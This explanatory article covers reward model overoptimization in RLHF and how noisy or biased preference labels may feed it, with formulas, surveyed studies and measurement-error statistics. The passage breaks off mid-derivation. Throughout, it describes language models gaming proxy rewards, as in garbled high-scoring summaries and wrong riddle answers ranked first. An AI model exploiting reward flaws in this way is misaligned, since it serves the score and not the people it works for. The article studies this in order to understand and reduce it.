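# How label noise in preference data shapes reward model overoptimization

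## Reward models and how optimizing them goes wrong

A reward model is a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt. It is trained on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator chose. AI developers then use its scores in place of human judgment to train a language model, because training requires far more scores than people could provide by hand. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

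A reward model only approximates what annotators want, and training a language model to score well on it pushes the language model toward answers where the approximation is poor. At first, the score and the real quality of the answers rise together. Then the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

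Overoptimization can occur even when every label is correct, as the best-known experiment on the subject showed. Human labels contain plenty of mistakes and disagreements, but this noise can't be the only cause of overoptimization, and it takes some work to determine what it does contribute.

### How choices become a score

Two papers from OpenAI set the pattern that most later work follows. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave annotators a Reddit post and two summaries of it, asked which summary was better, and released 64,832 of the resulting comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from summaries to instructions of all kinds; their InstructGPT models were the forerunners of ChatGPT. To collect labels faster, they had annotators rank between four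 and nine answers at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 labels and nine give 36. These labels overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, and they had to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step. (So a raw count of labels can overstate how much independent information a dataset holds.)

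To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate chess players and sports teams. It makes the chance of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depend only on the margin, which is the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

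Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When the margin is 0, annotators are equally likely to pick either answer. They pick the better answer about 73% of the time when the margin is 1, and about 88% of the time when it is 2. Under this formula, annotators will therefore often disagree about close pairs.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a label in which the annotator chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss is

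$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. If the reward model already puts the chosen answer ahead by 2, the label costs 0.13. If it has the chosen answer behind by 2, the label costs 2.13. A reward model that has learned nothing gives every pair a margin of 0 and pays log 2, or about 0.693, per label, a number worth remembering because some trained reward models barely improve on it.

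The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and developers set the zero point by convention. The trained model returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything annotators compared.

### Two ways to optimize against it

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which needs no further training. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The score is called a "proxy" because it stands in for human judgment. A larger n optimizes the proxy reward more strongly.

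To measure how hard, researchers use the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. It is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n there is a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let $u$ be the fraction of the original model's answers that have a lower proxy reward than a given answer. The original model's answers are spread evenly over $u$ from 0 to 1, while the best of n draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density. Since the average of $\log u$ there is $-1/n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For n = 1,000, this is about 5.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Because the formula depends only on n, best-of-1,000 sampling moves the answers equally far by this measure whether the reward model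 is worthless or perfect.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. In its example of a model with only two possible answers, equally likely, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is probably a safe assumption for paragraphs of free text but less safe for one-word replies.

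The other route is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's own parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers have usually done this with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), and they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \kappa \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Averaged over answers, the second term is κ times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues included it to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model trained. The policy that maximizes this objective, in a known result that Beirami and colleagues restate, multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Scoring errors go through the same exponential, so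 with κ = 0.1, an answer that the reward model overrates by half a point ends up about 150 times more likely, relative to the other answers, than it should be.

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers against an early version of their reward model, varying a penalty to control how strongly each was optimized, then asked annotators to compare the output with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference dropped below what the reward model predicted, and at the highest levels the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The most heavily optimized summaries were long and garbled, with invented words like "postponees" and strings of question marks, although a reader could still tell roughly what the post was about.

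### The gold reward experiment

Tracing such curves with human judges takes many labels because the differences between neighboring points are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and measured the gold reward of the results. All of these models were of the GPT-3 generation, small and old by the standards of 2026.

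The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance, and the gold reward of the original model set to zero, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported that reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to √KL. In the best-of-n curve, α is the rate at which the gold reward would grow without overoptimization, and β sets how quickly losses from overoptimization offset that growth. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between proxy reward models.

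The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, or n of about 150. The gold reward returns to zero at a KL divergence of 16, which would take around 24 million draws per prompt. Someone using best-of-n with an ordinary sampling budget may therefore see a plateau or a gentle decline, even though the formula predicts a collapse at much larger n. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gold reward returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

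The team chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they later ran n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning form is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. The team acknowledges that this can't be right, but the finite-slope alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

The clean curves are also averages over many prompts. For a single prompt the picture is much messier. Here is what best-of-n picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

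| n | Answer selected (in brief) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddle about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer is the sponge, but the proxy ranked another answer first once there were 30 candidates. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. Gold reward is the truth only by definition, and Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and what people want as the main thing their setup leaves out.

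Larger proxies did better. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fit all proxy sizes, and only β shrank as the proxy grew. Increasing the optimized language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made surprisingly little difference. The larger model started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

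The KL penalty, which developers add partly to prevent overoptimization, didn't change the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so it acted like stopping the training early. This result may depend on the experiment's settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so KL values from the two methods aren't comparable. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward.

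Dataset size is the variable most directly related to label noise. More labels gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't change as regularly with dataset size as they did with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance, and optimizing against them gained very little gold reward. Repeating the data made little difference. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives each answer in a pair an equal chance of being preferred. Four passes brought the loss to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger proxies didn't need fewer labels to start improving on chance, though the paper notes that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and could be an artifact.

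Later work has found the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, and uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better supported than the exact formula. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models in a best-of-n test up to n = 405. The standard Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores.

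Some developers have since avoided the problem by not using a reward model, which is possible only for tasks with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, drops the KL penalty. It also scores each answer by checking it against the known solution, and cites the exploitation of reward models as the reason for doing so.

### Overoptimization without a single wrong label

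Gao and colleagues always labeled the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred, even when the two were almost tied. The flip rate ε, the probability that a label is the reverse of what the true reward would give, was therefore zero. Human annotators often disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues show a pair of summaries on which seven annotators split four to three, where one summary covered more of the post and the other got its facts right.

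Wrong labels therefore couldn't have caused the decline in the gold reward. But the number of labels was limited, the proxies were smaller than the model they imitated, and optimization produced answers unlike those in the training pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to that last cause. (They also derive a formula for selecting on a noisy score, but under its assumptions the gold reward never falls.) Overoptimization in a system trained on human labels is therefore not evidence enough that the labels were at fault, since perfect labels would have produced some of it too.

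The experiment never varied label noise, so it doesn't show that noise is harmless. The closest thing to evidence is a footnote where the authors say they tried creating labels by sampling, presumably drawing each one at random with the probability that the gold model implies, and "observed noisier results". They give no numbers. They probably mean that the points scattered more widely around the curves, not that the curves peaked lower or declined earlier.

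The deterministic setup also conflicts with an assumption of the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the effect of label noise hard to predict from first principles. The loss assumes that the worse answer in a close pair is sometimes preferred. When that never happens, the labels show which answer is better but not by how much, and the proxy scores had to be rescaled afterwards to give sensible probabilities. Labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model do carry information about margins, since the labels for many similar near ties split almost evenly. Some randomness in the labels could conceivably help.

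It is still unclear whether noise adds to overoptimization, changes its form, or only makes each label less informative. If it only makes labels less informative, a proxy trained on 90,000 noisy labels should behave like one trained on a smaller number of clean labels, and collecting more labels should fully compensate for the noise. The loss might also be small, because peak gold reward grows slowly with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the explicit law for data size that was missing in 2022. They found that the peak grows in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, with both noisy and clean labels. Discarding half of 300,000 labels lowers √log M only from 3.55 to 3.45.

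If label noise worsens overoptimization, the gold reward should peak lower, or earlier, than the loss of usable data can explain. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and however much data they were trained on. If that holds, a proxy trained on noisy labels that did worse than one trained on clean labels, despite having the same loss on clean pairs, would point to some extra harm from noise. Noise could also change the form of overoptimization. For instance, the gold reward might drop where clean labels would have given a plateau, because the errors favor an irrelevant feature, such as length, and optimization then produces more and more of it. Collecting more labels with the same bias would not correct this.

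## What counts as noise in preference labels

Preference labels can be wrong for many reasons, and collecting more labels fixes only some of these problems. Random noise consists of errors that are independent of each other and of the answers' features, and these tend to cancel in a large dataset. Errors that depend on the pair, the annotator or some feature of the answers are called structured noise. They can add up instead of canceling if they favor the same kind of answer.

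Suppose someone asks a chatbot which planet is the hottest. One answer is short and correctly names Venus, explaining that its thick atmosphere traps heat. The other is three fluent paragraphs arguing for Mercury because it is closest to the Sun. If the true reward is higher for the short answer, any label that ranks the long one above it is flipped.

### Errors that more labels would average out

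In the simplest case, annotators click the wrong button with the same probability ε on every pair. If ε = 0.25, about a quarter of the labels are wrong. A majority vote of 5 annotators is wrong about 10% of the time, and a vote of 15 is wrong less than 2% of the time. Developers often buy only one label per pair, but a reward model pools evidence across similar pairs, so adding pairs has much the same effect as adding votes.

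Uniform flips are easy to simulate but not very realistic. Under them, a quarter of the annotators would prefer the long answer even if it were a string of random characters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make more mistakes on close pairs. The chance of a correct label is $\sigma(bm)$, where $m$ is the size of the margin and $b$ sets the annotation quality. At $b = 0$ the labels are random, at $b = 1$ they follow the Bradley–Terry model, and as $b$ grows the error rate approaches zero. With $b = 1$ and a margin of 3, about 5% of annotators pick Mercury. If the long answer also named Venus and only got a minor detail wrong, the margin might be 0.2, and 45% would pick it.

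Under Bradley–Terry noise, the chance of a labeling error depends only on the margin, which is the difference in reward between the two responses. The errors therefore don't favor length or any other feature for its own sake, and they average out over many labels. How often labelers disagree on a pair also indicates the size of its margin. Uniform flips don't provide this information because they give every pair the same split.

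Bradley–Terry noise can be large even when no annotator is careless. When Aouad and colleagues sampled 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. The same rate would result if every pair had a reward margin of about 0.68.

The same annotator can also judge the same pair differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one that drew on their personal information and one that didn't. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This fits the idea that close pairs are harder to judge, but with 46 and 29 comparisons the difference could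 be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the changes weren't reversals.

Annotators' day-to-day mistakes average out if they are independent, but not if annotators all start making the same ones, such as reading less carefully and picking whichever answer looks more thorough.

### Errors that more labels would leave in place

Some annotators would pick the Mercury answer every time because they like detailed explanations and don't check facts, so asking them again adds almost no information. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that annotators were consistent individually but agreed only weakly with each other when they rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. On repeated pairs, no rating moved by more than one point, even with the order of the responses reversed. Yet Krippendorff's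 alpha, an agreement statistic that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.373 between annotators for overall similarity. Similarity ratings aren't preferences, but the result shows that people can disagree without each answering at random.

As more people label the same answers, the share of labels favoring each answer converges on the share of the recruited population that prefers it. Hiring different annotators would change that share. It may also be unclear whether the minority is mistaken. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examined labels that new annotators disputed and sorted the causes into six groups. One group was plain mistakes, but others included subjective prompts that lacked context and differing criteria for a good answer.

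Averaging works worst when annotators share a bias toward some feature. Suppose annotators tend to trust long answers, and each has a 60% chance of picking a long but wrong one. A majority vote of 5 is then wrong 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both length and confident wording among the common sources of error in preference data. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of wording using language model outputs that varied in assertiveness, and found that assertiveness skewed the rate of factual errors annotators perceived. If most annotators share such a tendency, a larger dataset makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

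### Agreement is not accuracy

With human labels nobody can observe the flip rate directly, because nobody has the true reward. Researchers usually report how often two annotators agree. If both have flip rate ε and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

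The second expression gives the solution for ε that is below one half. Agreement of 75% implies ε ≈ 0.15, while an ε of 0.25 would produce agreement of only 62.5%. Label accuracy can therefore be considerably higher than the agreement rate.

A reward model can match an annotator's labels more often than another annotator does, so agreement between annotators is not a ceiling on its accuracy, though it is sometimes treated as one. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. But under the formula ε is about 0.17, so a model that always chose the better report would match a single expert's label 83% of the time. Even without the formula, if a fraction $p$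 of annotators prefer one answer, two of them agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is never more than the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is how often a model that predicts the more popular answer would match an annotator.

The formula also assumes all pairs are equally hard. Suppose annotators never err on half of the pairs and guess at random on the other half. They agree 75% of the time, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 15%, but the actual average is 25%. Since human labels are probably noisier on close pairs, flip rates calculated from agreement are likely to be too low even when annotators err independently.

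Shared errors do much more damage to the calculation. If $c$ is the correlation between two annotators' errors, then

$$a = 1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-c)$$

and agreement alone can't separate ε from $c$. With $c = 0.5$, agreement of 75% is compatible with ε = 0.5, meaning labels that carry no information about which answer is better.

In a less extreme case, annotators independently flip 15% of labels, so two of them agree on 74.5% of pairs. If a long but worse answer fools every annotator on a fifth of the pairs, agreement rises to 79.6%. The flip rate calculated from that agreement falls to about 12%, even though the actual rate has risen to 32%.

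*TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed with each other on almost 80% of 300 samples, while language models agreed with each other on more than 90%. The models may have been more accurate, or they may have shared more biases because they learned from much the same text. The agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Measured agreement and estimated noise rates

HH-RLHF is a widely used set of 160,800 training pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness, which Anthropic released in 2022. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that HH-RLHF's annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an equivalent figure of 77% for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. The last column below applies the independent-error formula.

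| Labels | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaP samples | Annotators with each other | Almost 80% | About 11% |
| Stiennon and colleagues' summaries | Researchers with annotators | 77% | 13.3% |
| Ouyang and colleagues' instructions | Annotators with each other | 72.6% | 16.4% |
| Research reports | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 17.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Researchers with annotators | About 63% | 24.5% |

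The calculation for the two rows with researchers assumes that researchers make as many mistakes as annotators. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the flip rate in HH-RLHF would be 37%. Wu takes the 63% agreement rate to imply baseline noise of 10–15%, which is too low under either assumption.

Agreement also varies with the subject. For the research reports, Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts. Agreement also depends on whether annotators can declare a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups labeled 209 pairs as better, worse or the same. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so in most of their disagreements one group saw a tie. If the annotators had been forced to choose, they would presumably have chosen at random for many of the ties. The form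 of the question matters too. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that about 60% of feedback can give contradictory preferences depending on whether annotators rate answers separately or rank them against each other.

Other researchers have tried to estimate noise rates without relying on agreement. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags likely errors, on five datasets:

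| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These rates are not reliable estimates of flip rates. The 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the classifier apparently saw each answer on its own and had to predict whether an annotator had chosen it. This can be impossible even with perfect labels, because a mediocre answer wins against a bad one and loses to a good one. In the three datasets with low rates, each answer has its own grade for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm, which is much easier to predict from one answer. The gap between 1% and 48% may therefore mostly reflect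 the kind of label.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to audit HH-RLHF. They showed the model each label alongside a similar prompt whose label seemed to conflict, and asked whether either label was wrong. Gemini marked as wrong 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen training labels and 18.4% of a random sample from the test set. These rates depend heavily on which model judges the labels. When two more models judged the test pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them, mainly because their thresholds for calling a label wrong differed. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but all three models confirmed only 38.

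Estimates of the flip rate for this one dataset range from about 15% to 37%. The independent-error estimate of 24.5% seems a reasonable middle value, but simulations that use it as their noise level should also test values well above and below it.

Researchers can also score annotators when several people label each pair. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) alternate between inferring the true preference for each pair from the votes and estimating how often each annotator reports it. Ties count as a third label, so an annotator who guesses at random would score about 0.33, and one minus the score isn't a flip rate. The inferred truth also comes from the annotators' own votes, so if most of them preferred Mercury, the method would tend to lower the scores of those who chose Venus.

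### Whether a label records a stable preference

All of these calculations assume that annotators have a preference to report. Wu tested how firmly they hold it using choice blindness, a method from psychology. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. On half of the trials, Wu then showed them a second page with only the answer they had chosen and asked them to justify it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

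Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The result is good evidence that people often don't notice when someone misreports their choice, and that the reasons they give afterwards are a poor check on a label. It isn't evidence that 91% of labels are unstable, because the swap came after participants had chosen, and Wu never asked them to choose between the same two answers again. They also had no reason to distrust the page, which didn't show the two answers side by side. In 69 of the 200 cases, participants drew on the answer they had originally chosen to justify their choice, compared with 42 where they drew on the swapped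 one, so at least some of the original preferences seem to have survived. The repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* test stability more directly, and people kept to their choice about two-thirds of the time. The 91% figure also doesn't provide a flip rate for Wu's separate experiments, which train reward models on deliberately flipped labels.

Participants in the same study agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels just 56.1% of the time. Wu used only short answers and short conversations, so the figure may not hold for the whole dataset.

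Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't reflect a preference. They propose sorting responses into four types: answers from people with no opinion, opinions made up on the spot, artifacts of the task, and genuine preferences. Their data come from two sets of ratings on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical items differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, which asks how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

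More consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If that pattern is real, inconsistency can't be treated as random noise. Part of the pattern could be an artifact of the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

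Ghafouri and colleagues' four types are a proposal, and so is their advice to exclude or downweight responses that show no real opinion. They classified only 44 repeated PRISM items, all selected because the scores conflicted, so the 57% they attribute to people with no opinion isn't an estimate for preference data in general. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether such filtering improves reward models. Ratings may also be less stable than choices, because an annotator who becomes more generous overall will raise both answers' scores without changing which one they would choose in a direct comparison.

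### Tired or distressed annotators

Fatigue could add random noise, if a tired annotator clicks at random, or structured noise, if they always pick the longer answer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches of sentiment labeling. Their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 to 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the three showed a consistent increase, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their long runs became more common. The study is small and covers a different task, but it suggests that annotators can change how they label as the work goes on.

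In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that annotators working under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no data from RLHF annotators. The evidence they cite for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and their paper sets out predictions and a plan for testing them.

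Their arithmetic is useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall chance rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits this exactly gives the comforting answer an extra 0.12 of reward. With a KL penalty weight of κ = 0.1, that extra reward would multiply the optimized model's odds of giving the comforting answer rather than its alternative by about 3.3.

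The 3-point shift doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, even if every annotator works independently, because the errors don't average to zero. Separately, correlation between annotators means that a large dataset holds less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators give one label each and work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 3-point shift and the 0.1 correlation are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

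## How statisticians handle measurement error

Psychologists, epidemiologists and economists were correcting for noisy measurements long before reward models existed. Their best-known result is that random error in a measurement makes its relation to other variables look weaker than it is, by a factor that depends on how large the error is relative to the true variation. This factor can't be used to estimate how much noisy preference labels weaken the learned rewards, because it applies to errors in a predictor and a wrong label is an error in the outcome.

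### Reliability and attenuation

Suppose a researcher wants to know how blood pressure affects a score for general health. A patient's true long-term blood pressure is $X$, but the researcher has only a single reading, $W = X + U$. The error $U$ averages zero and is independent of everything else. The reliability of the reading is the share of its variance that comes from the true value:

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(U)}$$

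If the health score is $Y = \beta_0 + \beta X + e$, a regression of $Y$ on the reading has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(U)} = \lambda\beta$$

The error adds nothing to the covariance, but it spreads out the readings, so the fitted line is too flat. Statisticians call this attenuation. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in notes for a short course on measurement error, give an example in which $X$ and $U$ have equal variance, so λ is 0.5 and a true slope of 1 becomes an expected slope of 0.5.

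Collecting more data doesn't correct the bias that measurement error can cause. *Berkson Error* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated studies with a true slope of 0.8. The average estimate was 0.538, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Larger studies would have produced narrower intervals around a similarly biased estimate.

A more flexible model doesn't help either. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2026) trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters to learn the line $y = 2x$ from noisy values of $x$. The network's predictions shrank toward the average by the same factor as a linear regression's, about 0.9 when the true values varied three times as much as the errors and about 0.5 when they varied equally. Penalizing large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, made no difference.

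The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the equivalent for correlations in 1904. Error in either variable leaves the covariance alone and inflates that variable's standard deviation by $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\lambda_X\lambda_Y}, \qquad r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\lambda_X\lambda_Y}}$$

If two tests with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0.40, the correlation between the underlying abilities is about 0.63.

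Researchers can estimate reliability by measuring the same thing twice. If the two errors are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the two measurements is the reliability, λ. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that, with two measurements of each variable, Spearman's formula assumes that the four errors are uncorrelated with one another and with both true values.

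Estimating reliability from repeated measurements usually assumes that their errors are independent. If two measurements of a variable have reliability λ and their errors have correlation ρ, the measurements correlate at $\lambda + (1-\lambda)\rho$ instead of λ. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the apparent reliability is 0.75, and dividing an attenuated slope by 0.75 recovers only two-thirds of the true slope. Agreement between annotators can likewise overstate their accuracy when they make the same errors. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, discuss food diaries, in which people tend to misreport their diet in the same way each time. Because repeated diaries can't reveal ρ, Keogh and White suggest redoing the correction with a range of plausible values.

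The other possibility is that errors in $X$ correlate with errors in $Y$. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists this among the exceptions to the rule that random errors weaken a relation, and gives the example of people reporting both their exposure and their illness on one questionnaire. Similarly, if a reward model and the human judges checking it both overrate long answers, the correlation between their scores will partly reflect the shared mistake. Spearman's correction would then inflate a number that was already too high. It can even produce impossible results, since an observed correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 "corrects" to 1.10. (Ordinary sampling error can do this too.)

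Error in one predictor can also distort the estimated effect of another. Suppose a researcher tests whether annotators favor long answers for their length alone by regressing ratings on length and on a noisy measure of quality. If longer answers tend to be better, the regression attributes to length some of the effect of quality that the noisy measure misses. It follows from a formula in Carroll and Ruppert's notes that the spurious coefficient on length is $(1-\lambda_1)\beta\gamma$, where $\lambda_1$ is the reliability of the quality measure among answers of equal length, β is the effect of quality on ratings, and γ is how much quality rises with length. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, β = 1 and γ = 0.4, length appears to have an effect of 0.2 even though the annotators don't care about it.

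### When the outcome is wrong

Now suppose the researcher measures blood pressure perfectly but records the health score with a random error $V$. The slope depends on $\mathrm{Cov}(Y+V, X)$, which equals $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,X)$ because the error is independent of blood pressure. The estimate is less precise but still correct on average. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, contrasts this case with yes-or-no outcomes, for which even random mistakes bias the estimate.

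The reason is that an error in a yes-or-no outcome can't be independent of the truth. A true 1 can only become a 0, and a true 0 can only become a 1, so the errors always pull toward the opposite answer. Let $\alpha_0$ be the chance of recording a true 0 as a 1, and $\alpha_1$ the chance of recording a true 1 as a 0. If $F(\beta x)$ is the true probability of a 1, then

$$P(\text{recorded } 1 \mid x) = \alpha_0 + (1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1)\,F(\beta x)$$

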